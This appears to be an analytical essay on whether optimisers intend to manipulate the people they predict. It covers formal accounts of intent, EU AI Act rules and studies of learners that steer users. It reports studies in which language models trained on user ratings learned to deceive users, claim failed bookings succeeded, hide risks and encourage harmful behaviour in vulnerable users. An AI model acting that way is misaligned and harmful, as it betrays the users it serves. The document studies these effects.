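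## Whether an optimiser intends the change it causes

Voters might authorise an agency to exaggerate a cure rate, but an algorithm can also arrive at 85% without anyone having decided to exaggerate. To call the result deliberate manipulation, we need an account of what it means for an algorithm, or the people who run it, to intend a change in someone else. The main accounts agree on whether an agency intends the change when it calculates how patients will react and when it ignores their reactions, but they disagree when it reaches the same 85% just by comparing scores.

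### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward or lowers its loss during training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Its influence is harmful if people are worse off on balance than they would have been without it.

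An incentive is easy to find in a causal diagram. A system has an incentive to change something if a path from its decisions to its score runs through that thing. In the cure-rate example, the path runs from the published figure, through patients' expectations and recoveries, to the agency's error. An agency that retrains has the same incentive but doesn't act on it, because each refit treats the recoveries as fixed. An incentive is therefore not enough for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues add that it isn't strictly necessary either, since an untrained system with random settings could behave manipulatively by chance.

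Whether the forecast does harm depends on what we compare it with. Compared with an honest 70%, the 85% forecast helps patients who would take the drug anyway and harms those who would otherwise have had the more effective operation. Carroll and colleagues also warn against using people's initial state as the baseline, because any significant change would count as harm, even becoming better informed by reading the news.

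The 85% forecast is clearly covert, so whether it is deliberate manipulation depends on intent. Carroll and colleagues see problems with requiring intent, because nobody agrees on how to measure it, but also with leaving it out. A system trying actions at random might once hit on one that is covert, harmful and rewarded, and it seems wrong to call that accident manipulation. They stress that talking about a system's intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

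### Tests of intent

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intent for an agent that maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs. The agent intends an action if it takes that action, has at least one alternative, and expects no alternative to be better.

To find out which outcomes the agent intends, they ask whether it would still have a reason to act if the outcome were already settled. An agent intends to affect an outcome O by doing a if O belongs to a minimal set of outcomes, S, for which

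expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of the best alternative, with S held at its values under a

The set is minimal if no smaller part of it would satisfy the condition. Minimality excludes by-products of the action but allows several aims at once. A man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead might still plant it if just one of them were going to die anyway, so the analyst has to hold both deaths fixed to remove his reason.

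For an agent to intend a particular result, that result must also be the best of those the agent thinks possible. If a patient dies during a risky operation, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

We can apply this to an agency that knows how patients respond and is choosing between forecasts of 70% and 85%. It prefers 85% because the expected error is 0.201 rather than 0.210. If the recovery rate were held at 74.5%, its value under the 85% forecast, publishing 70% would give an error of only 0.192, and the agency would have no reason to exaggerate. It therefore exaggerates in order to raise the recovery rate. Holding patients' expectations fixed instead gives the same figures, so the agency also intends patients to believe its forecast.

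The result depends on which alternatives we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the analyst choose a reference set, such as doing nothing or doing what society expects. Suppose we compare the 85% forecast with a forecast of 100% instead of 70%. With the recovery rate held at 74.5%, a 100% forecast would have an error of 0.255, so the agency would still prefer 85% because it is more accurate. By this test, the agency then does not intend to change patients.

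Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. Under his definition, an agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- It foresees, by its own estimate, that its action can cause the result.
- It aims at the result, either explicitly, because it wants it, or implicitly, because it could have chosen an action that it thought less likely to cause it.

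The result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who takes a very long shot and happens to hit still intended to kill.

The implicit version of the last condition is very broad. Someone who drives to work foresees a small chance of hitting a pedestrian and could have stayed at home, so under the definition as written, they directly intend the collision. Ashton argues that courts have to infer aims from actions, as when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head. He admits that a self-driving car designed to avoid all such results might never leave the garage. A finding of intent based on this condition alone is therefore weak.

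Ashton also defines three related kinds of intent. Under means-end intent, an agent directly intends any result its action must cause in order to reach its goal. An English court held on this basis that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption intended to corrupt an official. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it believes the side effect is almost certain to follow from its action or from achieving its goal. The standard example is someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die if the bomb explodes.

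An agent has ulterior intent if it is already committed to doing something in circumstances it foresees, and would intend the result when it acts. If an agency adopts a fixed rule for minimising performative risk, and foresees a drug that cures fewer than half its patients, it already has ulterior intent to lower that drug's recovery rate.

The two approaches differ on side effects. In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to the bomber example. The bomber does not intend the passengers' deaths under that definition, because he would plant the bomb even if they were certain to survive. Similarly, when patients give up an operation because of the 85% forecast, their choice doesn't improve the agency's score, so the agency doesn't intend it under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition.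 The agency does obliquely intend it under Ashton's definition if it knows that some patients will almost certainly make that choice.

The philosopher Marcia Baron requires less for manipulation. According to Carroll and colleagues, she holds that a manipulator must intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how, but need not be aware of intending to manipulate anyone. In law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

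### Four ways to choose a cure rate

Suppose four agencies each publish a cure rate for the same drug, and one of them retrains. Each new figure it publishes changes how many patients recover, but its calculations don't account for this effect. It would make the same choice if the recovery rate were held fixed, so it fails Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test. It also fails Ashton's, because it doesn't foresee the effect. The same is true of a newspaper that retrains until its forecast settles at a 95% chance of a bank run.

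Another agency uses plug-in optimisation, in which it estimates how patients respond and then calculates the best figure. This agency meets both definitions because it predicts that more patients will recover and needs this to happen to lower its error. It would meet them even if its model of patients were wrong, because both definitions depend on what the agent believes. Similarly, English courts can convict someone of attempting an impossible crime.

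However, a model of the response doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs. Lin and Zrnic describe a model of self-fulfilling prophecies in which a fraction β of outcomes match the prediction and the rest are unaffected. The cure-rate formula has the same form, with β at 0.3. An agency using this model intends more patients to recover, but its calculations include nothing about what patients think, so we can't find an intent to deceive in them. The agency first publishes random figures to estimate β. Ashton doubts that an algorithm intends the results of such exploration, since the purpose of exploring is to discover what those results are.

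A third agency uses the trust-region method, which has no model of how patients respond. Its current forecast is 70%. It publishes 71% for a while as a trial and scores the old forecast on the patients who saw the new one. Those patients recover at a rate of 70.3%, so the old forecast's error falls from 0.2100 to 0.2088. The agency estimates from this that the change in patients lowers its error by 0.0012 for each point it adds to the forecast, and it weighs this gain against the loss of accuracy on its current patients. Under the simplest version of the method in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, if the allowed step is large enough, the agency moves to 76%, then to 79.6% and 81.8%, and eventually approaches 85%.

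This agency knows how much a change in its patients would reduce its error, but has no estimate of the change itself. When it moves from 70% to 76%, it expects its error to fall from 0.2100 to 0.2064, including a reduction of 0.0072 from the change in patients. If it could have that reduction without moving, its error would be 0.2028, so it would prefer to stay at 70%. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it therefore intends to make patients easier to predict. But the recovery rate isn't one of the quantities it predicts, so we can't conclude in the same way that it intends more people to recover. Ashton's condition of foresight leads to the same two conclusions.

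The last agency runs randomised tests. It publishes a different figure in each of ten regions, records the average error in each, and adopts 85%, the figure with the lowest error. The procedure compares total scores without separating accuracy from influence, so it predicts only a lower error. By either formal definition, the software intends only that result.

| How the agency chooses | Does the software intend a change in patients? | Are its staff reckless about the means? |
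| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | No | Only if they ignore a serious risk they know about |
| Plug-in optimisation | Yes, it intends a higher recovery rate | Yes, if the risk to patients is unjustified, since they had the effect modelled |
| Trust-region method | It intends patients to be easier to predict, however that happens | Yes, if the risk is unjustified, since they had the effect measured |
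| Randomised tests | No, it intends only a lower error | Yes, if they know a figure can win by changing patients and ignore an unjustified risk |

### Intent without a picture of people

The last three agencies all end up at or near 85%, and their patients would notice no difference. It seems arbitrary to call only some of them manipulative because of what their computers store. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour defining intent by behaviour. They cite a definition that counts a system as manipulative if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone intentionally and covertly. Randomised testing could meet that definition without containing any representation of a patient.

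Ashton's view partly allows for this too. He says that some reinforcement learning systems don't explicitly predict the results of their actions but still plan implicitly, because their expected rewards carry information about which future states are desirable. A table of average errors carries similar information about forecasts, but it doesn't show whether a forecast scored well by being accurate or by changing patients.

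Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for intent in behaviour using work by Kenton and colleagues, who define agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. Suppose the influence of the cure-rate forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.1. After learning this, the plug-in, trust-region and randomised-testing agencies would all lower their forecast from 85% to 72.5%, while the retraining agency would stay at 70%. We could therefore tell which agencies use their influence from their forecasts alone.

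But the method doesn't work in the traffic example, where a forecast that favours a road makes it busier. If drivers' response weakened in the same way, a retraining service would change its forecast from 60.8% to about 66.4%, only because that would now be the accurate figure. So an optimiser's response to a change in its influence doesn't prove that it intends to influence anyone.

Carroll and colleagues have in mind a narrower sign of intent, that a system adapts to maintain or increase its influence. The three optimising agencies don't show it. When patients respond less, these agencies exaggerate by 2.25 points instead of 10.5, and the recovery rate rises only from 70% to 70.25%. An official determined to get 74.5% of patients to recover would exaggerate more. But intent doesn't require this sign, because people also do less of what they intend when it becomes less worthwhile. For example,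 a shopper who buys fewer apples when the price goes up still intends to buy them.

The agency that runs randomised tests could use the data it already has to score the losing 70% forecast on the patients who saw 85%. The 70% forecast would have an error of 0.192, compared with 0.201 for the winning 85% forecast. The 85% forecast is less accurate even for the patients who saw it, so it won by changing patients. This is the comparison in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, and the agency can make it without a theory of how patients respond. The comparison shows why the forecast won but doesn't show what anyone intended by choosing it.

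This comparison works less well for forecasts that come true. Suppose a newspaper could truthfully publish either a 40% or a 95% chance of a bank run, and picks 95% because its expected error is 0.0475 rather than 0.24. If the chance of a run were fixed at 95%, a 40% forecast would have an expected error of 0.35, so the newspaper would still publish 95%. By this test, the newspaper does not intend to make a run more likely, yet it chose that forecast only because publishing it would make a run nearly certain.

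We can repair the test by adding the irreducible uncertainty as a separate variable. If we hold it at 0.0475 while letting the chance of a run follow the forecast, a truthful 40% forecast would do as well as a 95% one. By the repaired test, the newspaper therefore intends to reduce uncertainty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intent depends on the choice of variables. In one example, a student studies to get both good grades and a job, but the job counts as intended only if the analyst adds a variable for her sense of accomplishment.

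Ashton's definition fits the newspaper more naturally. The newspaper foresees that publishing 95% will make a run more likely, and it can't get such a low error any other way while remaining truthful. So under this definition, it intends the higher risk as a means to that low error.

A more capable system might make the choice of variables harder. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system could represent the world using concepts unlike ours, so that its planning wouldn't look like planning to influence people's minds, even if it did influence them. An auditor who searched such a system for a variable called "belief" could miss the influence.

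### The people who choose the objective

The people who run a system can intend a change that the system doesn't represent. If a director chooses randomised testing because she wants the winning forecast to make patients more predictable, she intends the change and the software is her tool. Ashton notes that the law treats someone who deliberately uses an algorithm to commit a crime like someone who uses any other tool to commit one.

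A director who asks only for the lowest error after publication is harder to judge. If she knows that a higher forecast leads more patients to recover, and that a little exaggeration therefore almost always lowers the error, she can be practically certain that an optimiser will exaggerate. Under Ashton's definition, she at least obliquely intends the exaggeration. If she knows only that exaggeration is possible, she may be reckless. If she doesn't know even that, she may be negligent or not at fault.

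Ignorance is a weaker excuse for someone who avoided finding out. Courts sometimes treat wilful blindness, a refusal to learn an incriminating fact, as equivalent to knowledge. An agency that keeps the results of its randomised tests could check whether the winning figure did best because it changed patients. A director who forbade that check would have trouble claiming she didn't know.

Ashton points out that automation can make an unlikely harm likely through repetition. For example, if a platform runs a thousand independent tests, each with a 0.5% chance of selecting something seriously harmful, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. Staff who considered each test on its own might think the risk acceptable.

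*Quoine v B2C2*, decided in Singapore in 2020, suggests how a court might approach a programmer's state of mind. A trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate after a fault left it without market data. Its programmer had set that price months earlier. Because the program was deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote it. The court found no proof that he expected such a price to be accepted only by mistake, and let the trades stand. Ashton cites a commentator who thinks a system that learns its behaviour might need different rules, perhaps treating the programmer as principal and the system as agent.

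The English law of deceit fits the cure-rate example more closely. In Ashton's summary, a claimant must show that someone knowingly made a false statement of fact, intending the claimant to act on it, and that the claimant did so and suffered a loss. An agency that uses plug-in optimisation has a calculation showing that only 74.5% of patients will recover. An agency that runs randomised tests has similar evidence in its results, if its staff examine them. Patients who gave up the operation and stayed ill could show a loss, but those who recovered because they believed the forecast could not.

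### Objective or effect in European law

Some laws depend less on intent. Carroll and colleagues note that United States law requires intent for market manipulation, while United Kingdom law does not. The European Union's AI Act falls in between. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting ..." or group.

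In the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which Franklin and colleagues reproduce, the technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and do so in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm" to them or to others. The final Act keeps these conditions but changes "likely" to "reasonably likely".

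So a company can break the rule through the effect alone, without having the objective of distorting anyone's behaviour. Under Recital 29 of the Act, it need not have intended the significant harm either. But the word "purposefully" makes purpose relevant to the technique. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that "are designed or objectively aim to influence, alter, or control" someone's behaviour, and suggest that incidental manipulation may not qualify.

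An objective aim is easier to establish than a mental state. An optimiser that gets part of its score from changing people arguably has such an aim, whether or not it represents them. The influence of a system that retrains is much more plausibly incidental. The agency that runs randomised tests is a borderline case. Its software has no concept of a patient, but the agency designed the procedure to select whichever forecast scores best, even if the forecast does so by changing patients.

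The European Commission also expects companies to anticipate what their systems will do. Under its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a provider must not market a system that is "reasonably likely to behave" in a prohibited way, and should take feasible and proportionate measures against foreseeable harm. For example, if a chatbot may use manipulative techniques, its provider should build in safeguards before release. This makes it difficult for a company to defend itself by saying it had not looked at what its optimiser learned.

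The Act's research exemption lets developers experiment with manipulative techniques before a product reaches the market, but it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agency could therefore simulate how patients respond to random cure rates without coming under the Act, but it couldn't rely on the exemption if it used an AI system to publish those rates to real patients.

The 85% forecast would be most likely to break the rule where patients give up a better treatment. The figure is deceptive, it impairs patients' ability to make an informed decision, and people with a serious illness could suffer significant harm. Where patients have no alternative treatment, the forecast helps some of them recover, so it probably wouldn't meet the harm condition, although the figure is just as false. If staff worked out the figure by hand, the rule wouldn't apply, because it covers only AI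 systems.

It is harder to apply the rule to a true forecast, even when its consequences are worse. If a newspaper publishes an accurate 95% chance of a bank run, its readers' decision to withdraw their money is arguably an informed one. A lender that understates weaker applicants' chances of repaying may cause more of them to default by charging higher interest, without necessarily distorting their decisions. The hospital model that leads doctors to withdraw treatment causes grave harm, but its influence looks incidental.

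The rule may also miss slow changes in what people like. Franklin and colleagues objected that the draft protected behaviour but not preferences, so a system could change someone's tastes now and affect their behaviour much later. The final wording still refers to behaviour. A recommender that gradually made its users' tastes more uniform, and so easier to predict, might never cause a harmful decision that a regulator could identify. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers significant harms that build up over time, but doubts that it will prevent harm from months or years of seemingly trivial chatbot conversations.

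The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the Commission's guidelines as non-binding in *Prohibited practices* and says that each case needs its own assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Regulators in different countries could therefore reach different conclusions about whether an optimiser that has no concept of people is "purposefully" manipulating them.

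## How much learners gain by changing people

In the cure-rate example, the agency lowers its error by only about 4% when it changes its patients. If real forecasters gained no more than that, few would try, and the disputes about manipulation and intent would matter little in practice. Some researchers have trained algorithms in small simulated worlds to see whether the algorithms discover that changing the data improves their results. Others have measured how much real platforms can change people.

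### A prediction that pays off later

Krueger and colleagues built an early set of such simulations in 2020. In the simplest, a learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers vary around zero, so zero is the most accurate prediction for each. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for A, B is exactly zero at the next step.

A prediction just above 0.5 for A adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now, because 0.5² = 0.25, but it lets the learner predict B without error at the next step. Suppose A and B both normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected error of 2 at every step, while one that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for A has an expected error of about 1.25. Steering reduces overall error as long as B's normal variance is above 0.25. As with the 85% cure rate, the learner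 accepts some prediction error to remove a larger amount of irreducible uncertainty, but here the reduction comes one step after the added error.

Ordinary gradient descent uses only the current error, so the benefit of changing people does not affect its updates, and it passed the test. The incentive to steer was present, but Krueger and colleagues call it hidden because the learner did not act on it.

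They then added population-based training as an outer loop, a second algorithm that oversees the training. It trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it compares their latest scores, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

The loss function stayed the same, but a learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 for A tended to have a lower error when the outer loop compared the learners, so the outer loop copied it. The learners often ended up steering when the population was large, because a larger population is more likely to contain such an outlier. Shorter intervals between comparisons also made steering more common, because they gave the outer loop more chances to copy one.

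### Cooperating with one's past self

Another of the 2020 tests uses reward instead of prediction error. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent's move is the agent's own move from the previous round:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the current reward but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as failing the test because the agent gives up current reward to improve its later circumstances.

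Without an outer loop, the basic learning algorithm defected. With population-based training and a large population, agents often cooperated. Cooperation also appeared when the outer loop compared agents after every round, so it can't be fully explained by the outer loop waiting several rounds, until the benefits of cooperating have arrived.

Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and so benefits from having done so. Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0. If one of them switches to defecting, it earns ½ in that round, so the outer loop copies it. In the next round it earns −½, the lowest reward in the group, and the outer loop overwrites it. Each new defector does well for one round and badly afterwards, which allows cooperation to persist.

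The researchers tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each move, with no outer loop. This makes cooperating look better than it is because an agent mostly repeats its last move, so its estimate for cooperating comes mainly from rounds after it cooperated, and its estimate for defecting mainly from rounds after it defected.

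In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. This required giving the agent a made-up memory of a bad round of defection and setting up the first round as if it had just cooperated. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that a designer who scores a learner only on the present can get one that acts as if it were investing in the future.

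To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that accepts a lower score to make B predictable then leaves, and another learner gets the benefit. When the outer loop compares scores, the first learner looks worse than the one that replaced it.

In both tests, context swapping reduced steering to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. It was less effective with only ten agents and a comparison after every round, when agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

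### A simulated recommender

The third simulation resembles a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click and chooses one for the top position. The network learns only to predict clicks accurately. Users who like the top article become more likely to return, which changes the mix of users. Users also become slightly more interested in the top article's topic after seeing it, so individual tastes change too.

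Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training, which compared the recommenders' accuracy every ten steps, and 20 without it. Each trial used 20 recommenders. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

Users would have changed somewhat under any recommender, because the rules of the simulation make them change. The outer loop would also have improved accuracy even if users had stayed the same, by copying the better recommenders. So the researchers compared recommenders that were equally accurate. Those trained with the outer loop changed users less than the others did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. This suggests that the stronger learners owed more of their accuracy to changing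 users, but it doesn't show how large the gain was. Measuring that would require scoring the final recommenders on the original users as well.

Context swapping failed here. It had no clear effect on how much users changed when the outer loop was running, and it slowed learning when the loop wasn't. The twenty copies of the site started with identical users but then developed differently, so a recommender that suited one copy might not suit the next. The main result also depended on the settings, and held when the types of user were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

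The number-prediction and recommender simulations had predictive accuracy as their objective, so they bear directly on performative risk. They show that algorithms can learn to steer without being programmed to. But neither simulation involved real people, and Krueger and colleagues call their simulated news site an "extremely crude representation of reality".

### How power limits the gain

The simulations can't tell us how much a real firm could gain. Hardt and colleagues approach this by asking how much the firm can change people at all. They define its performative power, P, as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by replacing its current model:

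P = the maximum, over all models f the firm could deploy, of the average over people u of E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a person's data under the current model, z_f(u) is what it would be under f, and E is the expected value. Whoever applies the definition decides which people and data to include. For a video site, the data might be how many hours each viewer spends watching radical content, or what kinds of video each creator makes.

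Let L be the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Then a firm that simply fits a model to data from any past deployment has a performative risk close to the lowest possible:

PR(fitted model) ≤ PR(performative optimum) + 4LP

The proof starts from the fact that every model the firm could deploy produces a population within P of the current one, so any two models' populations are at most 2P apart. Moving from one population to the other changes a given model's average loss by at most 2LP. On the old data, the fitted model does at least as well as the optimum. After deployment, the fitted model's loss can rise by at most 2LP and the optimum's can fall by at most 2LP, so the gap between them is at most 4LP.

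For the cure-rate agency, let each patient's data be 1 for a recovery and 0 for a failure. Starting from a forecast of 70%, the agency could change patients most by publishing 0%, which would reduce the recovery rate to 49%. If a lower forecast never helps any patient recover, P is 0.21. The squared error on one patient changes by at most 1 when a failure becomes a recovery, so L is 1. The bound limits the agency's gain from steering to 0.84. The agency gains 0.009, about a ninetieth of that.

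So the bound is useful mainly for firms with very little power. If the agency could change only one patient in a thousand, it could gain at most 0.004. For a firm with a lot of power, the bound allows a large gain, but the actual gain may be zero. For instance, a forecaster that can shift an average but not the spread around it gains no accuracy from its power.

Experiments also can't easily show that performative power, P, is small enough for the bound to be reassuring about the firm's gain. P is a maximum over everything the firm could do, so an experiment that tries one change shows only that P is at least as large as that change's effect. If the effect is large enough, the experiment can show that the firm is too powerful for the bound to be reassuring.

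### Moving clicks on a search page

Hardt and colleagues derived one estimate from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. That study compared advertisements whose scores were just high enough for the top position with others that narrowly missed it. Being first rather than second added 0.0048 clicks each time an advertisement appeared, a 21% increase over the second-position average of about 0.023. If the advertisements one person sees don't affect what other people click, the search company's performative power over these clicks is at least 0.0048.

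Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment on ordinary search results in *An engine not a camera*. Their motivation was an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Regulators in such cases need to know how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page of results.

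The researchers had no access to Google's ranking algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged results on the user's screen. For each search, the extension chose an arrangement at random, such as the normal order or the first two results swapped. Rearranging the results took about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers used 45,625. They left out each person's first four days, when people might have been conscious of taking part.

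On Google, the top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, its share fell to 24%, a loss of 19 percentage points or about 44% of its clicks. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 points. On pages that also had a box of shopping results, advertisements, shopping boxes and a one-place demotion together reduced the top result's clicks by 66%. The effect of position seemed even larger on Bing, but only about 1% of the clicks came from there.

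The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted personally, so they may not be typical. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a demotion of two places, which makes it less likely that the result is limited to this group.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found that whichever result they put first received the most clicks on average. If a search engine ranked results by their share of past clicks, each of several different orders could therefore produce clicks that confirmed it. Google's own order still seemed to reflect relevance better than the alternatives, since its top result attracted more clicks in first place than other results did when they were moved there. Clicks therefore depend on both what people want and where the engine puts it, and the experiment could separate the two effects only because it changed the order at random.

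This is strong evidence that a search engine has power over real people's choices. It doesn't show that any algorithm learned to use this power, or that an engine would predict clicks more accurately by doing so. It also isn't evidence of lasting changes in people, since a person may click the first link because of its position without any change in what they want. The researchers assumed that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect what a person does in later searches, and kept their changes small partly to make that assumption reasonable.

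### Training on approval

Many commercial systems optimise for approval or engagement instead of accuracy. Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective, but the direction of steering can differ between objectives. Suppose 30% of users click on a recommendation. A system that earns money from clicks would do better if that rose to 50%, whereas a system scored on squared error would do better if it fell to 20%. The irreducible uncertainty is 0.16 at 20%, compared with 0.25 at 50%. Evidence that a system changes people to win approval is therefore only indirect evidence about performative risk.

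Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards replies that earned especially good ratings and away from those that earned especially bad ones. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. There were about 128,000 opening situations, in four settings:

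| Setting | How the model could earn good ratings | What it learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Users wanted support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip | Users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk users out of booking |
| Advice about trying something harmful | Users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later replies highly | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
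| Politics | Users liked agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the training method explored only through random variation in the model's replies. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

The advice setting is the closest to steering in the sense used in this debate, because the model raised its later ratings by changing what users did. In the therapy and politics settings, it mostly told users what they already wanted to hear. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, since the simulated users always had a good experience after making the harmful choice.

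Most therapy clients would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore ran versions in which only some users did, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice.

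An average can hide this kind of harm. If a system completely changed 2% of its users and left the rest alone, the average change would be 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator who looked at performative power across the whole population might conclude that the system hardly affected anyone. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language can also miss the harm. The trained models often scored no worse on them than the original model, and any difference disappeared when 2% of users were vulnerable.

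Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour in two ways, with limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from making them, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

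They also read the reasoning that one of the models wrote before replying. This reasoning usually justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, and often treated deceiving users as acceptable for that purpose. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent.

The study shows that models can learn to exploit people's ratings when the ratings reward it, but it doesn't show how often real ratings reward it. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and no real users took part. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback became better at misleading real evaluators about whether answers were correct. The researchers also expected the problem to get worse when training rewarded results over longer conversations, but when they tried up to ten turns, training was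 too unstable to test this properly.

### Evidence from people using real systems

Companies train deployed recommenders on what their users do. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes live tests of a video recommender trained on two sources of reward. One was a reward model, a separate system that estimates how much a user will like a video, and the other was feedback from users themselves. Training on the reward model increased time spent in the app by 0.269%, and training on user feedback increased it by 0.299%. For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, the larger increase is about 11 seconds a day.

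The developers argue that user feedback reduces the risk of an algorithm exploiting flaws in its reward, because the feedback "directly reflect[s] real user preferences". Williams and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Both are partly right. Real feedback avoids a reward model's mistakes, which an algorithm can exploit without benefiting users. But users can still reward something they will regret, or change their habits because of what the system shows them.

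The live tests can't settle this disagreement, because time in the app would increase whether the recommender had become better at finding videos people already liked or had made them keener on the videos it offered. The tests show that the recommender learned to increase engagement among real people, but not that it changed anyone's preferences or harmed anyone.

A recommender can also become more engaging by learning from a change in people's behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which this seems to have happened after a platform ran a campaign. In the paper's model, the platform starts with an estimate of how much a group of users likes a category, and recommends the category accordingly. If the estimate is wrong, everyday feedback may do little or nothing to correct it. The platform then temporarily recommends the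 category more often and updates its estimate based on how people respond.

For example, suppose half of a group would enjoy documentaries, but the platform estimates that only a fifth would and rarely shows them any. After showing the group more documentaries for a month, it corrects its estimate. The group then watches more documentaries and uses the app more, although in this model their tastes never changed. A researcher who saw only the increase in engagement might wrongly conclude that the platform had given them a taste for documentaries.

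Experiments in which people talk with AI systems, such as the disclosure experiment by Smith and colleagues, give more direct evidence that real people's beliefs can change. Sabour and colleagues found that systems with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, without instructions about which tactics to use. But in these experiments the researchers wrote the objective into the system's instructions. The systems hadn't learned that changing people's beliefs would improve a score, and the objective was neither accuracy nor approval. The experiments show what a system could do to people if training gave it a reason to change their beliefs.

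A platform could test for steering more directly by randomly assigning users to an old or a new recommender for several months. It could then show everyone the same selection of items for a week and have the new model privately predict what people in each group would choose. Suppose its average error was 0.20 for people who had used the old recommender and 0.17 for those who had used the new one. If the model had equally good data on both groups, the difference of 0.03 would measure how much more predictable to the model people became by using the new recommender instead of the old one. Otherwise, the lower error might only reflect better data on the new recommender's users. The platform could also ask people in both groups what they wanted to watch and whether they were happy with how their habits had changed, since the error alone couldn't show whether anyone was worse off.

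## Objectives that limit the reward for changing people

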